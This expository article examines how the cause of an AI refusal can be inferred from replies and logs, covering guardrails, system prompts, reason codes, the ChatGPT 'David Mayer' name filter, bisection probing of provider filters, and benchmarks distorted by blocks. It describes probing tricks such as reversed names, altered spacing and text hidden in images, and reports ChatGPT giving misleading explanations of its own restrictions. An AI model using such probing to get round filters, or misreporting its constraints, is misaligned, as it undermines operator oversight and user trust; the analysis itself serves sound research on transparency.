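# Can the Reason for an AI Refusal Be Recovered from Its Outputs and Logs?

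## What can cause a refusal and what record it leaves

An AI refusal is a response, error or silence in place of what someone asked of an AI system. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to produce more text. A refusal can begin in the model or in any of the components that companies put around it. The system may lack the information, a rule may forbid the answer, a filter outside the model may block it, or something may have broken. The user may see the same sentence in every case and be unable to tell from it alone whether to rephrase, look elsewhere or complain.

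In a hypothetical case, a customer of an online pharmacy asks the website's chat assistant how many tablets of a recently approved sleeping pill would be dangerous to take in one night. The assistant replies, "I don't have information on that."

That reply contains a *stated reason*, which is whatever the system says about why it refused. Read literally, the reply reports a *data gap*, meaning that information needed for the answer is missing from the model, the conversation or the documents the system searched. The *cause* of the refusal is the component or condition whose absence would have let the request through, and it need not match the stated reason. The cause could be a data gap or a *policy rule*, which is a restriction set by law, by the pharmacy (the assistant's operator) or by the developer (the company that built the model), wherever in the system it is enforced. *Faithfulness*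 is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. The pharmacy's reply is faithful if missing information stopped the answer, but not if the information was available and a rule prevented the system from giving it.

### From the question to the reply

In many commercial systems, a *guardrail* checks the question before the model receives it. A guardrail, also called a safety classifier, is a separate filter that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, the guardrail compares the question with all of the operator's policies in parallel. If it intervenes, the service discards whatever the model has computed and returns a preset message. The operator types this message into a field when setting up the filter, according to AWS's *Block harmful words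 and conversations with content filters*. If a pharmacy had typed "I don't have information on that", the service would return our sentence word for word with no contribution from the model. In the set-up that *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured, the model never received blocked questions.

The record behind such a block can be quite specific. *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, from the business software company Infor, gives a sample response whose only visible text is "Blocked due to policy violation." Its other fields list the category as violence, show that the input was flagged and the output was not, and show a count of zero tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

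If the question passes, the model reads it together with the *system prompt*, instructions from the operator that users usually cannot see and that come before the conversation. The pharmacy might have written "Do not discuss dosage limits." Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models gives a similar example, in which an airline instructs its assistant not to talk about current weather, even if a customer asks. Anthropic wants Claude to follow such an instruction whenever a legitimate business reason is plausible, stated or not, and to tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject. That reply would be faithful but incomplete. Under the same rule, another model, or one that the operator has told to plead ignorance, could answer with the pharmacy's sentence instead. Even the candid model may know only that the rule exists, because the operator need not explain it.

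Many assistants then search a collection of documents and have the model answer from what the search returns. The leaflet for the new pill may be missing from the collection, or it may rank too low in the results to be used. Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)* describes summaries that draw only on the top few results. Its main example uses three, so a leaflet in fourth place would contribute nothing. A permission filter may also have removed the leaflet from this user's results, or the connection to the documents may be faulty. *Vertex AI Search*, a customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes searches of company email and files that came back empty, with a status code for success and no error in the response or the logs.

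Some search products distinguish these cases with a *reason code*, a machine-readable label for a category of cause. Google Cloud's *Class AnswerSkippedReason (0.18.0)* lists separate codes for a search that found no relevant content, a violation of a policy the customer defined, and a failure to produce an answer well supported by the documents. With these codes, an operator could rule out several explanations of the pharmacy's reply. But the vendor decides how specific the codes are, and some cover several causes. The same list has a code for an "unhelpful" answer, which covers both questions that nobody could answer and answers in the wrong format. According to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine v1 API*, a related Google product has one policy code that applies whether the banned phrase was in the question or the answer.

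Without a useful document, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may not cover a recently approved pill. Developers can also remove knowledge from a model on purpose, and they train models to decline some requests that the models could answer. Under OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025), its models must obey users and operators except in specific categories that "require refusal or safe completion". A question about a dangerous number of sleeping pills could plausibly trigger such a trained refusal, and the model would generate the wording.

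Researchers often classify both ignorance and unwillingness as *abstention*. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) proposes that a system should abstain if the question is unanswerable, if the model's confidence in its response is too low, or if the question or response is poorly aligned with human values. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, uses a second language model as judge, with instructions to count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say" all as abstentions. That is reasonable for testing whether models abstain when they should, but nobody can use the resulting labels to find out why a model abstained.

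A refusal that the model itself writes tends to leave the least information in the record. Businesses' software sends requests to a model and receives replies through an API (application programming interface). Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three forms of refusal there. When a classifier intervenes, the reply carries the code "refusal" as its reason for stopping. When the input fails a validation check, the customer gets an error. When the model itself refuses, the customer gets ordinary text with nothing to mark it as a refusal. But according to Anthropic's billing guide for its Claude Fable 5 model, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both return the "refusal" code, and an additional field identifies the classifier. A customer who wants to count the model's own refusals would have to test which description is correct.

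A filter may also have blocked a complete and correct answer that the model wrote about the sleeping pill. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the question and the reply through a set of classifiers. On Bedrock, the guardrail can replace the reply with preset wording. The bill can then help show which one was blocked, because AWS charges for the model's work when the guardrail blocks an answer but not when it blocks a question. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that empties the reply. A programmer may have set the pharmacy's software to show the customer "I don't have information on that" whenever the reply is empty.

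Google's filter also gives the model no information about a block. If the customer asks why there was no answer, the model can only guess unless the pharmacy's software has added that information to the conversation. Google's codes are better evidence than the model's explanation. There is one set for blocked questions and another for replies that stopped early, and the second set distinguishes harmful content, sensitive personal information and a reply that reached its length limit. Both sets also include "other" and "unspecified".

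Some systems have a *fallback* that hands a declined request to another model, with or without telling the user. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a version in which the API customer can see the handover, because the response names the model that answered and marks the point where one model took over from another. Suppose the pharmacy's usual model has information about the new pill, but a classifier declines the question and an older model without that information takes over. If the older model replies "I don't have information on that", the reply is true of that model, but the person asking would have had an answer if the classifier had let the question through. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the older model. Those turns carry no handover mark, although the usage record still shows which model ran.

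Server capacity can also affect whether the pharmacy receives a refusal at this stage. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original policy refusal, which the pharmacy would not have received if the server had been less busy.

### When a rule works by removing data

A refusal can result from both a data gap and a policy rule, because the rule can cause the gap. Suppose a manager at the pharmacy decides that the assistant must not give overdose figures, and enforces the decision by keeping the leaflet out of the searchable documents. The assistant searches, finds nothing and reports that it has no information. The missing leaflet and the manager's rule both meet the definition of a cause, since the assistant would have answered if the leaflet had been in the collection, and the leaflet would have been there if not for the rule.

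The reply is accurate about the last step but leaves out the decision that a customer would most want to know about. An engineer repairing the assistant needs to know about the missing file, while a customer with a complaint needs to know about the rule. An answer to "what caused this refusal?" should therefore specify which link in the causal chain it concerns.

In a *counterfactual test*, which follows from the definition of cause, an investigator changes one suspected cause, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the refusal disappears. The pharmacy could add the leaflet, or delete a line of the system prompt, and ask again. For filters, AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a built-in setting that comes close to this test. In "detect" mode, the guardrail runs its checks and records the result but takes no action. In the sample record,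 the filter finds violence with low confidence, at a strength setting where even a low-confidence finding would normally lead to a block. The operator can see what the filter would have done and read the answer it would have suppressed.

The test can mislead when two safeguards, such as an input filter and a line in the system prompt, are each enough to stop the answer. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a careless tester would conclude that neither caused the refusal. Testers can avoid this mistake by also removing both together, but this multiplies the number of trials.

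Chance also makes the cause of a refusal harder to find, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical requests. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this variation, in logs from 15 deployed models, to estimate whether a refusal makes users less likely to return. John, a customer on a forum for Google's Looker software, reported that a change to his prompt fixed a document assistant on the first try, but that the problem returned when he asked the same question again. As an invented example, suppose that the pharmacy's assistant refuses the question about the pill six times in ten, whatever the system prompt contains. An engineer who deletes a suspect line and asks once has a 40% chance of getting an answer and blaming the wrong line. If the engineer asked ten times instead, all ten requests would be answered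 by luck in only about one in ten thousand such tests.

Holding the rest of the system fixed is also difficult when another company runs part of it. AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails, and operators get the updates automatically. A test next month may therefore use a different filter from the one that blocked the question today.

### Who sees what

The pharmacy's customer can see the text of the replies but not the system prompt or the search results. She can rephrase or repeat her question and compare the replies, which is a weak form of counterfactual test. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that Anthropic has published some of its system prompts while other developers keep theirs private. Even a full set of developers' prompts would not include the one the pharmacy wrote. An outside researcher starts with the same access as the customer, but might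 use a script to ask the question a thousand times and can learn more by paying for API access.

The API customer, meaning the business whose software calls the model, can see codes as well as text. Anthropic warns that a classifier refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. On Bedrock, AWS's *Test your guardrail* tells customers to turn on a trace with the request if they want to see what the guardrail blocked and why. If the trace was off when the pharmacy's customer asked her question, the pharmacy may have to run the question again, and the result may differ. Anthropic returns an empty category when a refusal fits none of its named ones, and describes this as a normal and permanent value.

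The operator sees its logs, which record events such as inputs, retrieved documents, filter verdicts and outputs. The operator is often also the API customer, but if a pharmacy bought its assistant from a software vendor, the vendor might have the codes. With good logs, an operator can usually tell whether the leaflet was in the search results and whether a filter fired. But it cannot see why the model declined when it had the leaflet and no filter fired.

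The developer is best placed to find causes within the AI system, since it can inspect the model, the data and rules used in training, and the classifiers around the model. But inferring a cause from a model's internal numbers is itself a research problem. The developer may also be unable to see causes that are clear to the operator. If the pharmacy manager removed the leaflet, the developer would find an empty search result and a model that responded sensibly to it. The rule behind the removal would appear only in the pharmacy's own records, if anyone wrote it down.

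### How much the sentence is worth as evidence

The customer who has only the text can still estimate how likely each cause is. The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out breakdowns and mixed chains for simplicity. Suppose that 70% of refusals on this site are data gaps and 30% are policy refusals, and that the sentence "I don't have information on that" appears in 90% of the data-gap refusals and 60% of the policy refusals.

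Out of 1,000 refusals, 700 come from data gaps, and 630 of those use the sentence. The other 300 are policy refusals, and 180 of them use it too. Her refusal is therefore one of the 810 that contain the sentence, and the probability that it comes from a data gap is 630/810, or about 78%. Although the sentence sounds like a plain statement of the cause, reading it should raise her estimate by only eight percentage points, from 70%.

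Before she reads the reply, the odds that the refusal came from a data gap rather than a policy rule are 7 to 3. The sentence appears in 90% of data-gap refusals and 60% of policy refusals, so reading it multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, to give 3.5 to 1. How much she learns from the sentence depends only on that ratio, however direct the wording. If both kinds of refusal used the sentence equally often, as happens when an operator sets one stock reply for every refusal, the ratio would be 1 and she would learn nothing from it. For her to be 95% sure of a data gap, the sentence would have to appear in no more than about 11% of policy refusals.

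She would have learned more from a refusal that did not use the sentence. Data gaps caused 70 of the 190 such refusals, so seeing one would lower the probability of a data gap from 70% to about 37%.

She also has no obvious way of knowing the starting figure of 70%. The operator could estimate it by tracing a sample of past refusals through its logs, and it can also use the filter codes in the calculation. Suppose that a filter code accompanies half of the policy refusals and 1% of the data gaps, regardless of how the refusal is worded. Many policy refusals would lack a code because the model's own refusals may not leave one. Of the 810 refusals with the sentence, about 96 then have a code, and 90 of those, or 93%, are policy refusals. Without a code, the probability of a data gap rises only from 78% to 87%, because the remaining refusals still include the model's own policy refusals.

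## ChatGPT's block on the name David Mayer

In late November 2024, users of ChatGPT noticed that it would not write the name David Mayer. Someone asked about it on Reddit on 26 November, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), and over the following weekend many people tried to get it to write the name. The usual reply was "I'm unable to produce a response", and some users saw "There was an error generating a response". The chat then ended, and Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024) reported that people had to open a new chat window to continue. Neither message gave a cause, although the second sounds like a technical fault.

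Other names caused the same error. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reproduced it with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Users found that it also occurred with the names of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a journalist at the business channel CNBC; and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that one of the site's readers had pointed out the Hood error about a year and a half earlier.

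Mayer's name attracted the most theories, partly because so many people share it. Some users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, had asked for his name to be removed, but he told the Guardian that he never had, ZME Science reported. Others thought of a theatre professor in Manchester, who died in 2023 and whose travel plans and bank transactions had fallen through because a Chechen militant on a terror watch list had used "David Mayer" as an alias. A third theory was that some David Mayer had made a request under the GDPR, the European data protection law that lets people ask companies to delete information about them.

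On Tuesday 3 December, when the block was already disappearing, OpenAI told the Guardian that an internal tool had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of ChatGPT's replies. Metin Parlak, a company spokesperson, declined to comment on individual cases but told the New York Times that there "may be instances where ChatGPT does not provide certain information about people", in order to protect their privacy. OpenAI also said that the tool had flagged Mayer's name for privacy protection, according to the Times report, which ran in India as Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*. TechCrunch asked about the tools and the process but received no further detail, according to Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI's ChatGPT crash at the name "David Mayer"?*.

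These statements partly explain the block on Mayer's name but not the blocks on the other five. OpenAI did not specify what mistake the tool made. It might have confused two people, acted on an invalid request, or blocked a name that too many people share. The business magazine Entrepreneur reported that the other five names still produced errors after the block on Mayer was gone. The word "mistakenly" may imply that those five were on the list deliberately, but OpenAI never confirmed this.

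### What users could work out about the filter

Missing knowledge was the easiest explanation to rule out. A model that knows nothing about a person can say so, ask which person the user means or make something up, and none of these ends the chat. After the block on Mayer ended, ChatGPT replied that the name "could refer to several individuals" and asked for more context, according to Entrepreneur.

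Users also had good evidence that a filter was checking the model's replies. 404 Media found that the error appeared whenever someone typed one of the names anywhere in a prompt. A filter on either prompts or replies could explain this, because a reply to a question about David Mayer will normally repeat his name. Requests that did not contain the name but would lead the model to write it were more useful. One user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Another changed the name on their own account to David Mayer and asked ChatGPT to recite the account details. Both requests failed. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute Zittrain co-founded, quoted his essay for the Atlantic, in which he wrote that ChatGPT also broke down when he asked "a question for which my name is the answer".

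Replies that broke off partway supported the same conclusion. In *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter described asking about the Chechen militant Akhmed Chatayev. ChatGPT used his real name repeatedly, started to list his aliases and then returned an error. The model had evidently been producing an answer when something stopped it around the point where "David Mayer" would have appeared. This is weak evidence without the other tests, because the answer got further when the commenter refreshed the page, and someone else in the thread had seen ChatGPT stop mid-sentence while discussing a poem.

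The filter seems to have matched an exact string of characters, regardless of whom the string referred to. ChatGPT would talk about "David de Rothschild". One user got Mayer's name to appear on the screen with a different kind of space between the two words, but the next ordinary mention of the name brought back the error.

These tests do not rule out a second filter on the user's input. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped. Either the model had copied the hidden name into its reply, or a filter was also checking the input.

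Businesses and developers could learn more about the cause of the refusal than ordinary users could. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, and Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps. A developer could therefore send the same question to OpenAI's models without ChatGPT's surrounding software and get no refusal. This comes close to a counterfactual test, although the model in the API may not have been identical to the one in the app. The result places the cause in the ChatGPT product and makes it unlikely that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid these names.

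ChatGPT's own answers did not help explain the block. While the block was in force, ChatGPT claimed to have no restrictions on writing specific names outside certain privacy and copyright cases. After the fix, it told Cuthbertson (2024, *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*) that the cause might have been "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", or a problem with its filters. It told the New York Times that it wasn't sure what had happened. As with Google's filter, the model may have had no information about the block. These answers were probably guesses, and the first was misleading.

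### Why the names were on the list

The tests could not show why a name was on the filter's list. A privacy request, a threat to sue and a clerical error would all put the same string there and produce the same message. To infer the reason, users had to rely on what they knew about the people named.

Hood's history with OpenAI was the clearest. ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. He threatened to sue for defamation, and Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. That same month, Turley complained publicly that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. But he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had posted about using the GDPR to have his data deleted.

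No single explanation covers the rest. Zittrain has lectured on the "right to be forgotten", but he said that he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him and did not know why his name caused an error. Nobody had a good explanation for Faber. Reporters also tried names that should have been blocked if the theories were right, and some were not. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name caused no error. The New York Times cites both Zittrain's and Turley's work in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the names of other authors cited there caused no error either. So neither suing OpenAI for defamation nor being cited in the copyright case was enough to get a name blocked.

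The pattern is harder to trust because users presumably did not try names at random. Someone who suspects that OpenAI is hiding its critics will try critics and lawyers first, so a list built from such attempts will contain many critics and lawyers whatever the rule is.

Journalists disagreed about whether anyone knew the reason. Techdirt accused Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, of falsely claiming to know why the names were blocked. Edwards replied in the comments that the names were on a hard-coded filter that originated with the Hood settlement and existed to stop ChatGPT from making up information about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this. They were partly answering different questions. Edwards had good evidence for the mechanism and a reasonable case for how the filter began, but neither explains why OpenAI added Faber. OpenAI's silence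 is weak support for his account, since the company had a policy of not commenting on individual cases and would presumably have stayed silent even if he was wrong.

OpenAI's refusal to discuss whether a right-to-be-forgotten request lay behind the block is also very weak evidence that there was one, because a company that never discusses individual cases would refuse either way. One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought that this refusal, combined with OpenAI's admission that it had a tool that hides names, indirectly confirmed such a request.

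### Finding three paragraphs among 1,024

Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, did this kind of probing more systematically after running into a block by accident. He was testing six language models on a guessing game. One copy of a model sees a set of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and must identify the target paragraph by asking yes/no questions of a second copy that sees only the target. The largest sets had 1,024 paragraphs and allowed ten questions, because each answer can at best halve the set and ten halvings reduce 1,024 to one. The paragraphs alone came to about 126,000 tokens per set.

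Two providers, both hosted in China, rejected some of these prompts. Z.ai, which runs GLM-5.3, rejected every prompt with 1,024 paragraphs and returned a code for "potentially unsafe or sensitive content". Moonshot, which runs Kimi K3, rejected sets of 512 and 1,024 paragraphs as "high risk". Smaller sets passed. Neither error showed which paragraph was responsible.

Potash located the paragraphs by *bisection*. The tester splits the rejected set in two and submits one half. If the provider blocks it, that half contains a trigger; otherwise, the trigger should be in the other half. The tester then splits the half with the trigger and repeats this until one paragraph is left. If the set contains several triggers, the search finds one, and the tester removes it and starts again. The method assumes that one paragraph is enough to cause a block. If two paragraphs cause a block only in combination,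 they could end up in different halves, and both halves would pass.

Potash narrowed Moonshot's block to individual paragraphs in 105 calls. The search cost little because the provider did not charge for rejected requests and he could cut off successful ones after a few tokens.

The main difficulty was that Moonshot's verdicts were inconsistent. It blocked ten identical requests in a row, but had passed two earlier requests with the same prompt. Because a false pass sends a bisection into the wrong half, Potash accepted a block immediately but accepted a pass only after three in a row. As a rough illustration, suppose that the filter misses a trigger one time in six, as in those twelve requests, and that five of the ten steps test a half containing the trigger. Accepting every first verdict would give about a 60% chance of searching the wrong half at some point. The three-pass rule reduces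 that chance to about 2%.

The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation treats each request as independent and the filter's misses seem to come in runs. The filter refused seven of the eight Moonshot games with 1,024 paragraphs, but the other finished normally. A full game sends the paragraphs eleven times, so the filter must have missed all eleven requests, which would almost never happen if each had an independent one-in-six chance of getting through. Three requests in quick succession could all fall within the same run of misses.

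The search on Moonshot identified three paragraphs. One was about the Cheng Kung-class frigates of Taiwan's navy. Another was about Luo Longji, a Chinese intellectual, early promoter of human rights and victim of a political purge. The third was about Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. On Z.ai, Potash identified only the Simon Cheng paragraph, and he writes that he never tested whether the other two would also trigger its filter. But he replaced only one paragraph before running the Z.ai games, so the other two were apparently still in the prompts that went through.

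### From the trigger to the rule

The three paragraphs are much stronger evidence of a rule about politics than the six names are of a rule about lawsuits. Potash had drawn his paragraphs at random from Wikipedia, and he knew that the other 1,021 had passed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a filter unrelated to Chinese politics had picked out these three.

The exact rule is still unclear. The Cheng paragraph mentions that Cheng was accused of "soliciting prostitutes", which he denies, so a filter for sexual content could also explain the block. Potash deleted the sentence with that phrase and sent the paragraph to Z.ai again, and it passed. But the same sentence also described Cheng's detention by the Chinese authorities, so the test showed that the sentence mattered but not which of the two suspected causes was responsible. Potash says that separating them would require removing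 each on its own.

He also did not directly test whether a filter or the models caused the blocks, a distinction that matters for anyone counting guardrail and model refusals separately. He proposes running the two models, whose weights are public, on a local machine with the same three paragraphs. If they processed the text normally, the provider's software would be the likely cause.

More tests of this kind could show quite precisely what a filter blocks, but not who wrote the rule or why. ChatGPT's users knew almost exactly which characters triggered the block for the six names and could predict the next error, but Zittrain still could not tell whether his own name was blocked because of a request, a legal precaution or another mistake. Each possibility would call for a different response from him, and only OpenAI's records could distinguish them, provided that someone had recorded a reason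 when adding the name.

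## Telling a guardrail's refusals from the model's own

Potash left open whether a filter or the model had rejected his prompts. A company that runs its own guardrail can often find out with a text search. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Haoyu Zhang and nine colleagues did this for systems they had assembled. They wanted to know what share of the refusals came from the guardrail, because safety tests usually report one figure for the whole system and readers attribute that figure to the guardrail.

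### Counting blocks and refusals

The guardrail in the main experiment was WildGuard, a classifier that checks the text of each request before it reaches the model. If WildGuard classifies the request as unsafe, the system returns a fixed sentence and never calls the model. Otherwise the model receives the original request and can answer or refuse. No request can therefore be counted as both a block and a model refusal.

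To count the blocks, Zhang and colleagues searched the stored replies for the exact fixed sentence. A looser search for similar wording would have picked up some of the model's own refusals. Those have no fixed wording, so a second language model read the remaining replies and judged which were refusals. Neither step requires new requests, so an operator that has kept its replies can also split the results of an old test. The guardrail's share of the refusals is then:

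share = guard / (guard + model)

In one test, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests to InternVL3-8B, an open-weight model. The guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the other 72, so the guardrail accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45%. In another test, the guardrail blocked 98 requests and the model refused about one, so the guardrail's share of refusals was 99%. In a third, the guardrail blocked nothing, so its share was 0%.

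The share depended on what the guardrail could read. In the 0% test, the harmful text never reached it. In the 45% test, it read the sender's original message. In the 99% test, the researchers gave it a plainer statement of the request than a deployed guardrail would receive, so that figure could not occur in real use.

The count of blocks is exact, but the count of model refusals depends on a judgement. Running the judge again on the same replies changed the result by at most one point. The definition of a refusal makes a bigger difference. In 13 of the 34 model refusals, the model refused and then partly answered. If those 13 are excluded, the guardrail's share of refusals rises from 45% to 57% (28 of 49).

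The model's refusal count may also vary between runs. InternVL3 refused 75 of one set of 100 requests with no guardrail, but 91 of the same requests behind a guardrail that blocked none. The guardrail passed every request on unchanged, so the two counts should match. Either the model behaved differently or the researchers counted its refusals differently.

The method suits guardrails that check the request. A filter that checks the reply, as ChatGPT's filter on the name David Mayer apparently did, may replace a refusal the model had already written. The visible reply would then count as a block, and only a saved copy of the model's original reply would show that the model had refused too.

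The operator also needs a block message that the model wouldn't write on its own. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." An operator that used this sentence as its block message would mistake many of the model's own refusals for blocks.

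Logging the guardrail's decision avoids the problem. The system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) records the decision, the boundary it checked, the policy version and the final outcome for every interaction. The version number helps if the policy changes between a refusal and the investigation. The routine metrics leave out the prompts and replies, so an operator with only those metrics could count blocks but not resend a blocked request to see what the model would have done.

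### Requests that either would have refused

Zhang and colleagues also compared two guardrails in front of InternVL3, using the same 100 harmful requests. With the first, the system refused all 100 requests, and the guardrail made 99 of those refusals. With the second, the system refused 91, but the model made all of those refusals because the guardrail could not read the part of the input that contained the request. A buyer who saw only the two totals might reasonably have thought the guardrails about equally good.

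The difference became obvious when the researchers put a guardrail with the same blind spot in front of Pixtral-12B, a model that refuses much less readily. Pixtral gave harmful answers to 59 of the 100 requests, compared with 60 without a guardrail. InternVL3 had given 7 behind the same guardrail. An operator that credited the guardrail with InternVL3's refusals and then switched to Pixtral to save money would not have expected so many harmful answers.

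A high share can overstate the guardrail's effect. When WildGuard could read the requests in full, it blocked all 100, for a share of 100%. But InternVL3 refused 96 of the same requests without a guardrail, so the guardrail caused only about four of the 100 refusals. For the other 96, either the guardrail or the model was enough on its own, as with the pharmacy whose input filter and system prompt both forbid an answer. Pixtral refused only 14 of the requests without a guardrail, and for that model the same 100 blocks reduced harmful answers from 45 to zero.

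The paper states that the share divides up a system's refusals and does not measure the harm prevented. A log can show which component produced a refusal, but to find out whether the request would have succeeded without the guardrail, the operator has to let it through and look at the model's reply. The "detect" mode on Amazon's Bedrock allows this.

### Counting from outside

An outsider who sees only the replies does not know which sentence to search for. Looking for a recurring sentence instead is unreliable, as GPT-4o's habit shows, because a repeated sentence could come from a guardrail or from a model with repetitive training. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that Llama-3.1-8B also had a stock sentence, "I can't fulfill that request".

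Outsiders who can send their own requests can see status codes and response times, which a file of saved replies doesn't include. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who used these signals and the style of wording to separate guardrail blocks from model refusals, with an average F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the proportion of identified cases that are correct with the proportion of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Their result is close to the operator's exact count, but Hackett and Garraghan first had to probe each system to learn how it responds.

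Researchers who run their own guardrail can still lack inside access to the model vendor's filter. When Zhang's group sent one type of prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies to 82–93% of the requests. The group scores every empty reply as a refusal, so simply dividing refusals between their guardrail and the model would have counted the vendor's blocks as the model's refusals. To measure the guardrail's share of refusals, they used models that they ran on their own machines, with no vendor filter.

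### When a benchmark scores blocks as failures

Evaluators who confuse the two sources may credit a guardrail with refusals that came from the model in a safety test, or conclude that a capable model can't do the task in a test of ability.

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented documents, such as receipts and letters. Its main table ranks models by F1 for the facts they recovered, with an unanswered puzzle counting as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 came last with 0.023. A content filter blocked 585 of its 600 attempts, and one connection failed. On the 14 puzzles it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

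Fable 5.1's score of 0.023 almost entirely reflects the filter. The model averaged about 0.98 on the 14 puzzles that got through, but that total was divided by all 600. The leading model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 0.966 across all 600. Several of the 14 puzzles were among the hardest, but puzzles that pass a filter are not a random sample, so they do not show that Fable 5.1 would have matched GPT-6 Sol. Depending on how it would have done on the blocked puzzles, its score without the filter could be anywhere from 0.023 to almost 1. Eisner describes such scores as lower bounds, but the table is still sorted by them.

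Two other models near the bottom of the table show the same problem less obviously. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 had nearly equal scores, 0.628 and 0.625, but Kimi K3 lost 157 attempts to failed connections, while Fable 5 lost 206 to the filter. Counting only the puzzles each model answered, Kimi K3 scored about 0.85 and Fable 5 about 0.95. This comparison is also imperfect because the models answered different puzzles.

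The blocks can also distort comparisons within one model. Each puzzle appeared with its question stated, with no question, or in formal notation. Claude Opus 5 returned refusals for all 120 puzzles in formal notation but answered many of the prose puzzles. A researcher who scored the refusals as errors might conclude that Opus 5 cannot read logical notation.

The evidence that a filter was responsible is good but incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5, also made by Anthropic, answered all 600 puzzles, so neither the benchmark's software nor a filter on all of the company's models can explain the blocks. Eisner records them as blocks by the provider. If that label is based on Anthropic's "refusal" code, some of the 585 could be the model's own refusals, because Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether the model's refusals also return that code.

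### The 123 errors from gpt-oss-120b

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, had to work out the source of a refusal from an error code. They asked five language models to sort 6,675 prompts, most from collections of malicious coding requests, into requests for working code and requests for information. The models only had to label each prompt with one word, not carry it out. Four labelled every prompt. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, initially produced 131 errors. Eight disappeared on retrying, but the other 123 persisted as HTTP 403 ("forbidden") errors.

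The researchers had accessed gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models, in this case OpenInference. Young and Moody attribute the 123 errors to a content filter at OpenInference that rejected the prompts before they reached the model.

The pattern of errors suggests a filter of some kind. Of the 123 prompts that returned errors, 115 came from a single collection of 520 explicitly harmful requests, an error rate of 22%. The rate across the other 6,155 prompts was about 0.1%. An outage or a faulty account is an unlikely cause, because a harmless test message, "Say OK", went through with the same account and model during the same period. A model's own refusal would also normally arrive as text, not as an error.

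The evidence for OpenInference in particular is weaker. OpenRouter's documentation says customers can configure guardrails that block a request before it reaches any host, and these also return a 403. An exhausted spending limit returns a 403 too, according to OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*. A spending limit would not block only one collection of harmful prompts, and it would also have blocked the "Say OK" message. But that message can't distinguish a filter at OpenInference from one at OpenRouter, because either would let it through.

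gpt-oss-120b labelled all 6,552 prompts for which it returned a reply. If a researcher had counted the errors as the model's refusals, it would have looked like the only one of the five models that refused to label harmful prompts.

The errors had a small effect on the study's results, although the paper is inconsistent about this. Each prompt received the label that at least three of the five models chose, and four prompts ended up with no label. According to one passage, none of the four involved a gpt-oss-120b error, but according to another, all of them did. The second must be right, because five votes between two options always produce a majority, so a prompt could only go unlabelled if a vote was missing. In these four cases, the remaining models split two to two.

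The local run that Potash proposed for his blocked paragraphs would also work for these 123 prompts, because OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If the model labelled them normally, that would confirm that something outside it had caused the errors, but it wouldn't identify which company's filter was responsible. The original error messages might identify the filter, because when a request fails moderation, OpenRouter attaches the reasons, up to 100 characters of the flagged text, and the name of the provider that asked for the check.

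## Claude Fable 5: reason codes and a hidden safeguard

Anthropic's API can now return a code for the policy area involved when a classifier refuses a request. But when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of the model's safeguards gave customers no sign that it had intervened.

The other new safeguards were visible to users. They were classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, which means using Claude's outputs to train a competing model. When one fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement that users would always be told of the switch, and said the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

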